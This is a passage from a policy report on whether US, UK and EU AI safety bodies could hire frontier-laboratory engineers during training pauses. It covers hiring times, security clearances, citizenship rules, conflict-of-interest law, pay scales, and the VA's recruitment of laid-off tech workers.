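Before 2025, federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job, according to the Office of Personnel Management. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to cut this to under 80 days. Security clearances take longer. For late 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of the background investigations, reported roughly 140 days for a Secret clearance and 250 for Top Secret. Those figures covered the fastest 90% of cases for contractors' staff, and the agency has since been working through its backlog, so they are only a rough guide to how long a new hire would wait.

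The table compares these times with three lengths of pause. It assumes that a suitable vacancy is open on the first day, that the engineer applies at once, and that a clearance investigation starts only after the ordinary hiring process ends.

| Route into the job | Days needed | Six-week pause (42 days) | Six-month pause (182 days) | Two-year pause (730 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hire at the 80-day target | 80 | 38 days late | 102 days to spare | 650 days to spare |
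| Ordinary hire at the older average | 100 | 58 days late | 82 days to spare | 630 days to spare |
| Average hire, then Secret clearance | 240 | 198 days late | 58 days late | 490 days to spare |
| Average hire, then Top Secret clearance | 350 | 308 days late | 168 days late | 380 days to spare |

In practice some of these stages overlap. An agency can start a clearance investigation once it has made a conditional offer, and can sometimes grant temporary access during the investigation. The Frontier Assessment notice doesn't list a clearance, so a new employee could begin unclassified work after the ordinary checks. Other assumptions in the table are optimistic, because few engineers will apply on the first day of a pause and many will want to see whether it lasts.

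The February notice accepted applications for 20 days, almost half of a six-week pause. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day stops would both have ended before applications closed. For pauses like those companies carried out in 2026, the share of candidates hired in time is therefore close to zero, whatever the other factors are. A six-month pause is long enough for an ordinary hire, but probably not for one who needs a clearance before starting. A two-year halt is long enough for any of these routes.

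### Citizenship

NIST stated that the research scientist post required US citizenship. Most federal civil service jobs require it, and Top Secret clearances normally do too. A laboratory can hire a Canadian, Chinese or Indian researcher on a work visa, and many of the people whose work a pause would stop will be on such visas.

Good figures on citizenship inside the laboratories are scarce, so the evidence is indirect. According to the National Science Foundation's annual survey of new doctorates, about six in ten of the computer science doctorates that American universities awarded in recent years went to people on temporary visas. This figure overstates the barrier to hiring because some of those graduates later become citizens, but it also leaves out people who trained abroad and moved to the United States to work. The estimate that two thirds of top AI talent in the country was educated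 elsewhere also includes people who later became citizens.

In the invented cases, the eligible share is 0.7. If only half of the people willing to move were citizens, the high case would fall from 28 hires to 20, and the low case from 3.5 to 2.5. No plausible pause is long enough to change that share, because permanent residents must usually wait five years to become citizens, and many skilled workers from India wait longer than that just to become permanent residents.

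### Shares and the former employer

Once the engineer starts work, section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids them to take a substantial part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or a child under 18. Testing a named company's model counts as a particular matter, and a rule aimed at the few companies that train frontier models probably does too. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful.

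An exemption for small holdings allows a government employee to work on a matter involving a company in which they own up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares. Before Anthropic's flotation on 19 November, someone joining the government from the company could not use this exemption for their Anthropic shares, because the shares were private. It now covers someone who keeps a small holding, but not an engineer with millions of dollars in one company.

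An engineer who still holds Anthropic shares has three options: recusal (staying out of matters that affect the company), asking the agency for a written waiver, or selling the shares. An agency can grant a waiver only if it judges the holding too small to affect the person's integrity as an official, which would be difficult to argue here. Recusal works well in a large department with plenty of unrelated business, but CAISI tests the models of a handful of companies, so an engineer with shares in one of them would be unable to do much of the job. The agency's ethics officers would also have to decide whether testing OpenAI's models affects the value of Anthropic, its competitor, directly enough for the conflict-of-interest ban to apply.

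The remaining option is to sell the shares. An agency that orders an employee to sell must normally allow a reasonable time, up to 90 days. Before selling, the employee can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which they must receive before the sale. If they then reinvest the proceeds within 60 days in US government bonds or broad investment funds, they pay no capital gains tax until they sell those investments. The certificate doesn't cover income tax that fell due when the shares vested.

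The imagined engineer might have a $4.8 million share grant that vests over four years. After 18 months, shares worth $1.8 million at the original price have vested, and they are now worth $3 million because the price has risen. An engineer who resigns at that point gives up the remaining 30 months of the grant, originally worth $3 million, and no government rule can compensate for that loss.

- If they paid income tax when the vested shares were worth $1.8 million, selling now produces a gain of $1.2 million. At a federal rate of 24%, the certificate postpones a bill of $288,000.
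- If income tax fell due only at the flotation, as it does under many private companies' share plans, and the shares were worth $2.8 million that day, the gain is $200,000. The certificate then postpones $48,000.

The tax deferral is therefore valuable to an early employee whose shares rose over many years, but worth much less to people whose income tax came due when the company went public.

For recruits who hold laboratory shares, the timing of a sale causes more trouble than the tax. An average hiring process that began on 30 November 2026 would finish on 10 March 2027. If Anthropic's staff face a 180-day lock-up on selling shares, an engineer hired from there couldn't sell until 18 May, ten weeks into the new job, and would have to stay out of work involving Anthropic until then. Staff at a laboratory that has not yet gone public may need the company to arrange a buyer or agree to the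 sale.

Selling the shares ends the criminal problem but not the recusal. Under the general ethics rules, for a year after leaving an employer, a government employee should stay out of matters in which that employer is a party, unless an ethics official decides that the government's need for them outweighs the appearance of bias. An engineer who resigned from Anthropic in early March 2027 could not normally work on its models until March 2028. During a one-year pause, they would normally be unable to examine the systems they know best, although they could test other companies' models and help design test methods. A farewell payment outside the laboratory's normal pay scheme can extend the recusal to two years, so a laboratory that let someone's shares vest early because they were going into government could make them less useful there.

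The rules most restrict the people the talent claim is about, those who would serve during a pause and then return to their laboratories. Section 208 treats an organisation's interests as the employee's own if the employee is negotiating for a job there or has an arrangement to return. Someone promised their old job at Anthropic would be barred from acting on matters affecting Anthropic for as long as the promise stood, even after selling all their shares. The laboratory couldn't make up the difference in salary either, because federal law forbids most outside payments for government work. The kind of tour of duty Kratsios described therefore works best if the engineer resigns with no agreement about a later job.

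### Four days in April

Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, came closer than any other laboratory researcher to running the centre. In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked him for the job, but within days Chris Fall, a science administrator from the first Trump administration, had the post instead.

According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also reports a four-day tenure and gives the Anthropic connection as the reason for his removal. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna called Burns a respected researcher and wrote that many people believed hostility towards his former employer had driven the decision (Khanna, 2026).

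A Commerce Department official gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, saying the department was grateful for Burns's willingness to serve but had decided to go in another direction. In this account, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 23 April in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Fall. The site had first written that Burns would leave the centre, but later changed the story.

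Both accounts of the timing may be accurate, because a new federal employee can be four days into a job and still be completing the entry paperwork. They differ on why Burns was dropped. The department's statement praised Fall's scientific leadership and gave no reason. The Anthropic explanation relies on unnamed sources, but it is plausible because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The government's view of Anthropic wasn't uniform, though, as Mitchell noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model at the time. Officials may also have preferred someone who had already served under Trump.

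Other candidates saw what happened to Burns, whatever the motive. Ethics law treats past employment at a laboratory as a reason to stay out of that laboratory's affairs for a year, but Burns appears to have lost the whole job over it. The risk is probably greatest for staff at Anthropic, which announced the longest of the 2026 delays. Someone who resigns from a laboratory has no right to recover their unvested shares if the government withdraws the job in the first week.

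### A centre without a director or public reports

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks", and Raman would stand in until then. On 8 November, 111 days after the resignation became public, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader. That is longer than an average federal hire takes, and the director would set the direction of everyone else's work.

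In June, officials told the centre, CAISI, to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the president's latest executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a section on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

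Members of both parties complained. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 30 June, asking them to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that more research from its experts would help American companies compete (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna was concerned specifically about losing the centre's findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre had earlier published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

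The halt matters for recruitment because AI doctorates who ranked employers in 2020 rated government poorly on, among other things, the freedom to pursue their research interests. The research scientist notice of December 2025 addressed that concern by listing "research papers for publication" among the team's products. Six months later, the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The order as first reported covered reviews of models and may not have applied to other papers, but by November ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. Researchers at laboratories may also have to work in secret, but they are well paid.

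Control of the staff was meanwhile moving towards the White House. The Information reported on 12 October, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for a story on ABC News, said that by November CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

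Critics quoted in that story fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more prominence and money. For a recruit, the second view has some merit. The centre's evaluations had little influence when Mythos and Fable were blocked, and if an engineer's manager works in the White House, people there may read the results. But an engineer who leaves a laboratory to see it independently checked will care a good deal about who can change a report before anyone else sees it.

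### Which obstacles are political

Some obstacles to hiring laboratory engineers would exist under any president. The salary ceiling, the citizenship requirement and the law on financial interests apply to the whole federal government. Changing them for one small office would take an act of Congress or, for some of them, special permission that agencies rarely get. Slow hiring is an administrative problem, and it is the only one of these obstacles that a longer pause would ease by itself.

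CAISI and its parent agency decide when to open a vacancy, how long to leave it open, and whether a cyber specialist must arrive with a Top Secret clearance or can start on unclassified work. With enough warning of a pause, the centre could save several weeks by advertising and collecting applications before the pause began. It had no warning of the 2026 pauses, which were unannounced.

The administration could have kept Burns, filled the director's post and continued publishing under the same laws and with the same $10 million. Salary caps and slow paperwork stop people who have decided to apply, but politics puts people off applying at all, including those rich enough to ignore the salary, and a pause would not reassure them.

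The administration could reverse these choices in a week by naming a respected director and releasing the reports, but a recruit would still have to guess whether the change would last. A full four-year appointment starting in early 2027 would run two years past the next presidential inauguration, so no one now in office can promise how it will end. Transformer suggests that writing the centre into law would protect it from some of these political changes and might help it attract talent. For an engineer with money from the flotation, that part of H.R. 9363 could matter more than the extra $10 million.

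## Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office

UK AISI and the European AI Office face rules on pay, citizenship and paperwork similar to those that hold back CAISI, but they have dealt with them differently. UK AISI persuaded the civil service recruitment watchdog to let it skip open competition, and it pays its technical staff far more than ordinary officials. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, hires under the same staff rules as other EU institutions. UK AISI has grown faster, but the AI Office is the only regulator of the three, because it can fine a company or order it to take a model off the European market.

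### Who works at UK AISI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the article's figure probably covers only technical staff.

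The institute has £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money were spread over three years, the annual budget would rise to about £106 million.

Several leaders of the UK AI Security Institute came from laboratories. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. All three joined while the laboratories were training models at full speed. So did the staff who, the New York Times reported, had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some called a "tour of duty", the phrase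 Kratsios used about CAISSI. Evidently, some laboratory staff will work for a government even without a pause.

Engineers idled by a pause would still bring the institute knowledge of how companies train their models. The institute's researchers find safety gaps in finished models, but the companies do not tell them how those models were trained. Someone who has run a training team knows this in detail, although a confidentiality agreement would limit what they could share.

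One of the institute's main attractions is access to several frontier models before their release, but companies grant that access voluntarily. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute wrote in September that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By the time of the article, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testers were working on the latest models again. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Engineers considering a move to London have reason to be equally cautious, since the access could be interrupted again.

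### Pay by grade

The AI Security Institute's job notice for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed on 19 July 2026, lists the whole technical pay scale. Each salary combines a base with a technical allowance.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
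| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salaries look like ordinary civil service pay. The AI Security Institute has advertised a strategy lead's post, which requires a deep understanding of how Whitehall works, at £54,415. A Level 5 engineer's base salary is only £7,000 higher, but the engineer takes home about twice as much as the strategist because of the allowance. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so at Level 7 it comes to about £21,600, or 15% of total pay.

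Total pay at the AI Security Institute seems to have stayed the same while laboratory pay rose. In an earlier notice, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the total at each level was the same as in July 2026, but base salaries were 8% to 10% lower. When the institute raised the base, it cut the allowance by the same amount, so staff got a slightly better pension but no increase in total pay.

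UK AISI's maximum salary of £145,000, which The New York Times converted to about $195,000, is close to the $197,200 ceiling at CAISI, its American counterpart. UK AISI outgrew CAISI with a much larger budget and a legal way around the slowest part of government hiring, not by paying its best engineers more.

### How class approvals work

The institute found that route in an existing law, so it needed no new legislation. The steps are as follows.

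1. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent watchdog, interprets this duty and audits departments for compliance.
2. Section 12 lets the watchdog except an appointment from that duty if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if a government employment scheme requires it.
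3. The watchdog has defined ten kinds of exception, which the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists. They include temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. In most cases a department can make a temporary appointment of up to two years without asking.
4. A department must ask first if the job's rank or salary reaches Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, which is the level of a director. The minimum for that band was £97,000 when Kate Owen, who runs the watchdog, explained the rules in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.
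5. A class approval removes the need to ask each time. The watchdog approves a type of appointment, under set conditions, before the department knows whom it will hire.

UK AISI needed special treatment because of the fourth step. Its pay reaches £105,000 at Level 5, so temporarily hiring an engineer who manages nobody required the same approval from the watchdog as appointing a director without a competition. The higher the institute set its pay to compete with laboratories, the more of its hires needed this approval.

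The institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute said that the people it wanted normally start work one week after applying. That seems quick even for a laboratory, and it may describe the most sought-after candidates better than the typical one. In its business case, the department argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that government had nobody with the specialised skills the roles required.

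The watchdog agreed to a pilot in which the institute could appoint a small number of people, but only to certain types of role and after several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute had to report on the appointments and meet the watchdog regularly. Once it had shown that it kept to the conditions, the watchdog expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions the parent department could make. The watchdog called this "earned autonomy" and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

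The institute's public account does not give the size of the allowance or how long hiring now takes. The one-week figure is the pace the institute was competing against, not a measure of its own hiring speed.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 of the scheme's more senior appointments at UK AISI from April to September 2025, including research engineers, software engineers, a senior research scientist, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 are temporary, 24-month appointments. The list leaves out junior staff and anyone whose name is confidential, so the institute hired more people than this, but its senior technical intake under the scheme was probably closer to eight a quarter than to fifty.

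Hiring without open competition makes it easier for ministers and managers to give jobs to their friends, which the rule exists to prevent. Owen traces the rule to the Northcote-Trevelyan report, the Victorian reform that ended patronage in the British civil service. In 2024, after public interest in several appointments by exception, the watchdog reviewed departments' use of their own powers that summer. It was largely satisfied but recommended tighter approval forms and tracking. Exceptions are fairly common, and the Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 4,498 among about 60,500 appointments in the year to March 2025. But favouritism is hard to spot in a small group of specialists who all know one another from a few companies. The interviews and published names are meant to reassure outsiders about this.

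### Vetting and residence

Everyone who joins UK AISI must pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, which confirms identity, employment history and the right to work in Britain. The institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check. Some posts need security check (SC) clearance, which allows regular access to secret material, and a few may need developed vetting, the most intrusive level.

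The institute doesn't expect candidates to already have a security clearance. In the July 2026 notice for an SC-level post, it promised to sponsor the successful applicant's clearance. CAISSI's cyber team does not offer sponsorship.

The residence requirement is harder to meet. Applicants for the SC post should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, while the earlier notice for the strategic awareness team set a minimum of two. The notices were for different teams, so the requirement may vary by role rather than have become stricter. Most people who train models at OpenAI and Anthropic in California would normally fail to meet either version.

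Posts that don't require SC are much more open to foreign nationals. The institute says it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality, and Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, is an American who came after studying at Harvard. A Chinese or Indian researcher whom CAISI could not hire might therefore find work in London if they could get a visa. For work that doesn't involve secrets, the pause chain's "share eligible" could be higher for UK AISI than for CAISI.

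Vetting at the lower levels is tolerably quick. In recent years UK Security Vetting has aimed to finish most Security Check (SC) cases within 25 days and most developed vetting within 95. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the agency had fallen behind, especially on developed vetting, so these targets are only a rough guide to what a recruit would face today. Even if the 25 days are working days, an SC case that began on the first day of a six-week pause could finish before the pause ended. But vetting starts only after the institute has chosen someone, which also takes time.

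### How long people stay

A 24-month appointment suits someone who wants to work in government temporarily. An engineer hired in December 2026 could stay until December 2028, nearly two years after Anthropic plans to restart pretraining. The department needs the watchdog's consent to keep a temporary appointee beyond two years, or to appoint the same person by exception again within 12 months. One of the ten exceptions allows a department to make a temporary appointee permanent, and the institute also fills some jobs by open competition, so appointees don't always have to leave when their term ends.

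With 100 technical staff, all on two-year terms without extensions, the UK AI Security Institute would lose 50 people a year and have to hire 12 or 13 each quarter to replace them. The real number is lower because some staff are permanent. But the first appointees on the 2025 list reach the end of their terms in spring 2027, and the institute will need some of its hiring capacity to replace those who leave.

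The watchdog's lists cover arrivals and contract lengths, but not where people work afterwards. Many will presumably return to companies, since people on a tour of duty expect to go back. The government's business appointment rules may delay them, because departing civil servants can need permission for jobs connected with their official work, and their department can impose a waiting period. This gives laboratory staff who want to return as soon as training resumes a reason not to take a government job.

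Joining can also cost senior people money. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026. Hogarth told the New York Times that he had a mortgage and that it "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

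### The European AI Office's powers

The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document how the models work, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with biological or nuclear attacks, large-scale hacking, mass manipulation and loss of control over the model.

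Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to act against companies that fail to do this. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order safety measures, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sorts them into two groups. Some companies had to answer questions about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. More than 30 others had to explain their copyright compliance and summarise their training data. Lawyers and policy officers can do much of the work of reviewing the copyright and training data answers. Judging whether a laboratory's security answers are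 true requires people who have worked on such systems. The office would also need such people to run its own evaluation, which is the next step available to it.

During a pause, checking whether companies had stopped training would probably fall outside the AI Office's present duties, which mostly concern models already on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

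### Thirty-six people

Estimates of how many people at the European AI Office oversee the most capable models range from 36 to about 40. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gives 37. The New York Times put it at about 40 in September. These staff work in unit A3, one of six in an office of about 145 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

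On 31 July, AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was expanding by 38 people. That would double the unit, but 38 is so close to the existing head count that the article may be describing the team already in place. The New York Times figure from two months later also supports this reading.

Outsiders think the unit, which has 36 staff, is much too small. Dagens PS reports that the work will probably need more than 150 people. Eight think tanks sent the European Commission an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Reaching that number in about four years would mean adding about 31 people a year, as well as replacing those who leave.

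The unit has had trouble filling even its top job, which had no permanent holder from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole AI Office, ran the unit during that time. In January 2026 the European Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. He had no direct experience of AI safety. His knowledge of how the Commission builds a case may be useful at a regulator whose fines will end up in court, but an engineer leaving a laboratory would find fewer people they know in its leadership than in UK AISI's.

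At least two people with laboratory experience joined the European AI Office. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google in Zurich. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined in early 2025 and left within two years. The European Commission doesn't publish the names of junior officials, so there may be other such recruits. Schellaert's departure may point to a retention problem, but a single case can't establish a rate.

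### Contracts, pay and passports in Brussels

The AI Office recruits under the Staff Regulations that cover all EU institutions. Permanent officials normally enter through EU-wide competitions, and the European Court of Auditors found in 2020 that these took more than a year on average. The office has therefore relied heavily on contract agents, who go through a lighter selection process. The European Commission normally limits their time on such contracts to six years. Member states can also lend the office their own experts.

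For contract agents with a university degree, basic pay runs from roughly €4,000 to €8,000 a month, depending on grade and experience. People who move from abroad usually get a further 16% allowance, and EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax. At the top of the range, a contract agent with the allowance would earn about €111,000 a year. UK AISI's maximum pay is about €165,000, although British income tax takes a larger share. Dagens PS attributes much of the slow recruitment to the rigid pay scales.

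Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that follows EU AI policy, told Politico that money alone wouldn't fix the problem. He wants the European Commission to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. British experience partly contradicts his point about contracts, because UK AISI attracted laboratory staff with two-year terms. Job security probably matters less to a rich researcher taking a short government job than to a 30-year-old moving a family to Brussels.

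Recruits to the European AI Office must normally be citizens of an EU country, although the rules allow exceptions for temporary and contract staff. This excludes most Americans and, since Brexit, the British, including those at Google DeepMind in London. The many French, German and Polish researchers who work in California remain eligible. If one laboratory engineer in ten held an EU passport, finding 50 eligible recruits would require 500 engineers willing to take the job, more than six times the 80 who choose government in the high case of the pause chain.

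The European Commission has less room than UK AISI to make exceptions, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any change to the Staff Regulations. But the AI Office can get expertise without hiring anyone. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, with Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as its lead adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The office can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who stays at a laboratory through a pause might tell the regulator more through that channel than as a new recruit, who would have to learn the job first.

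### Fifty engineers in three months

The past growth of both bodies gives a first test of whether either could take on fifty laboratory engineers in a quarter.

| | UK AISI | AI Office's safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 100 technical | 36 to 40 |
| Time taken to reach that size | about 10 quarters | about 8 quarters |
| Average growth per quarter | 10 | 4 to 5 |
| Fifty hires compared with that average | 5 times | 10 to 11 times |

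These averages understate past hiring because some of the people each body recruited have left. Neither body was trying to hire fifty people at once during the years they cover, so the averages reflect the usual pace of hiring more than the fastest pace possible.

UK AISI, unlike CAISI, could afford to hire laboratory staff. Fifty engineers at Level 7 would cost about £8.3 million a year in pay and pension contributions, an eighth of its £66 million budget before the new funding arrives.

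The institute would need more vacancies and a larger allowance of exceptions. In October 2026 its recruitment page listed eight openings, and at least four of those only invited people to express interest. The law can allow more exceptions in an emergency, and Owen cites the recruitment of large numbers of staff for Britain's Covid-19 Test and Trace scheme as an example. Most of those jobs didn't need rare skills, so the precedent is better evidence that such hiring would be legal than that it would be practical. The practical problem is the time needed for interviews. If the institute interviewed each laboratory applicant for four hours and accepted one in four, it would have to do 800 hours of interviews in three months, mostly using senior researchers who also have models to test.

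Candidates' circumstances would delay hiring more than the institute's procedures would. Engineers in California can usually resign at short notice, but they would need visas and would not meet the residence condition for SC posts. Engineers in London may already meet that condition, but senior staff in Britain often must give three months' notice, and some at Google DeepMind may then have to serve a paid non-compete period. Neither group could fill fifty posts by the end of the quarter, even if the institute made every offer in the first two weeks.

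UK AISI is still more likely than the AI Office to hire laboratory staff quickly. If it knew a pause was coming, had interviewed people beforehand and hired mainly those already living in Britain, it might have 15 or 20 new staff at work within three months and close to 50 within six to nine. That is a guess based on its past hiring pace, its budget and the watchdog's earlier decision to raise the allowance. The AI Office spent 18 months without a permanent head for the unit that would receive these engineers, and three months into a pause it would probably still be selecting candidates.

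## US government hiring during and after the technology layoffs of 2022 to 2024

The technology layoffs of 2022 to 2024 are a better guide to what engineers do after losing their jobs than the 2026 pauses, during which Anthropic and OpenAI kept paying their staff. Amazon, Meta, Twitter and many smaller companies laid off large numbers of people while federal agencies had technical jobs to fill, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set out to recruit the laid-off workers.

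About 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2022, half of them in November, according to Federal News Network's *VA expects new pay model for federal IT workforce*. Layoffs.fyi, which tallies announced job cuts worldwide, lists roughly 165,000 for 2022, 264,000 for 2023 and 150,000 for 2024. Such counts usually include everyone a technology company dismisses, such as recruiters and sales staff.

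The rest of the economy was still hiring, and American unemployment was 3.5% in December 2022. In a ZipRecruiter survey from that period, about four in five people who had found work after a technology layoff had done so within three months. The survey left out anyone still looking, but it suggests that agencies had to move quickly to hire the better candidates.

### The appeal from Veterans Affairs

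The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, and its IT office has more than 8,000 staff. In November 2022 the office's recruiters used LinkedIn and other tools to identify about 4,900 employees of Amazon, Meta and Twitter to contact. They also put up a web page that translated federal job notices into terms the industry would recognise. In December the office had about 1,000 vacancies and held a job fair that drew up to 500 people.

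VA also opened an email inbox for people who had never applied for a federal job. Its chief technology officer, Charles Worthington, said in Government Executive's *'It's a Great Time' for Laid off Tech Workers* (2022) that candidates too often send a résumé to an obscure posting and then hear nothing for a very long time. Hundreds of people wrote in, though they still had to apply through USAJOBS. Kurt DelBene, who ran the IT office and had spent most of his career at Microsoft, presented a move to VA as temporary, saying in Axios' *VA official hopes laid-off tech workers will take on a new mission* (2022) that "no one needs to be making a decision for the rest of their life."

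A month later VA's vacancies had fallen to 744, with 178 people waiting to start and 361 candidates earlier in the hiring process, according to Nextgov's *VA's Initiative to Recruit Laid Off Tech Workers is Paying Off* (2023). Officials credited the drive with filling about a quarter of the vacancies.

Few of those first 256 posts can have gone to people who answered the appeal, because VA had filled them, or possibly cancelled some, by mid-January. VA took an average of 109 days to hire someone in the 2023 fiscal year, and 89 days at its central office. That count may start before a candidate applies, but someone who lost a job in mid-November would still typically have started work in February or March. The 178 people waiting to start, and the 361 behind them, are more likely to include laid-off technology workers.

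When officials described the drive, they did not say how many of the 4,900 they had hired, or how many recruits came from large technology companies. The best substitute is an upper limit based on the 1,000 recent hires the IT office had made by May 2024. Even if all of them had come from the layoffs, which is very unlikely, they would be 1% of the 100,000 people who lost their jobs in 2022 and a smaller share of the total by 2024. Two Republican congressmen complained in 2024 that three former Microsoft employees were working as senior advisers to DelBene, and called it "inappropriate favoritism". These are the few recruits from a large company who can be traced, and they were not engineers answering an advertisement.

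### The special salary rate

A special salary rate is a higher pay scale for an occupation in which the government struggles to compete for workers. In July 2022, a group of agencies led by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) proposed one for IT staff to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. OPM approved it in January 2023, but the government-wide version then stalled because some agencies could not afford it. VA went ahead alone, using powers from a 2022 law on veterans' health care, and began paying the new rate on 16 July 2023.

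By then, eight months had passed since VA began appealing to laid-off workers, and DelBene had been promoting the raise since December. The raise averaged 17%, or about $18,000, for more than 7,000 people, according to Federal Times. A 2022 report by several agencies put the gap between public and private IT pay at 66%. If that means private pay was 66% higher, the raise cut the gap to about 42%.

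The evidence that the raise brought in recruits is mixed. VA had already met about 97% of its hiring target for IT specialists by 28 July 2023, less than two weeks after the rate took effect, although the promise of the raise may have helped. VA told Congress in May 2024 that it had made the 1,000 hires under the new rate, nearly half of them since the previous October. If the count began with the raise, VA made more than half of those hires in the eleven weeks before October, which is implausibly fast, so the count probably includes existing employees who got the raise. Federal News Network's *House VA Committee leader demands 'airtight case' for VA IT employees* reports that retention also improved, but technology companies were cutting staff at the time, so there were fewer jobs to leave for.

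Matt Rosendale, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the programme, objected that hundreds of the people getting the raise were budget analysts, executive assistants and similar staff. The more relevant group for AI is the 60 or so of VA's most senior IT staff who got no raise because they had already reached the legal salary ceiling. A frontier researcher would enter government at or near that ceiling. In November 2024, more than a year after the raise, DelBene told a House hearing that government salaries were still too low to compete for the most sought-after cybersecurity experts, according to MeriTalk.

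### The AI hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, started the National AI Talent Surge. One of its aims was to hire people who could write and enforce rules on AI. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which led the surge, reported on its first five months in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

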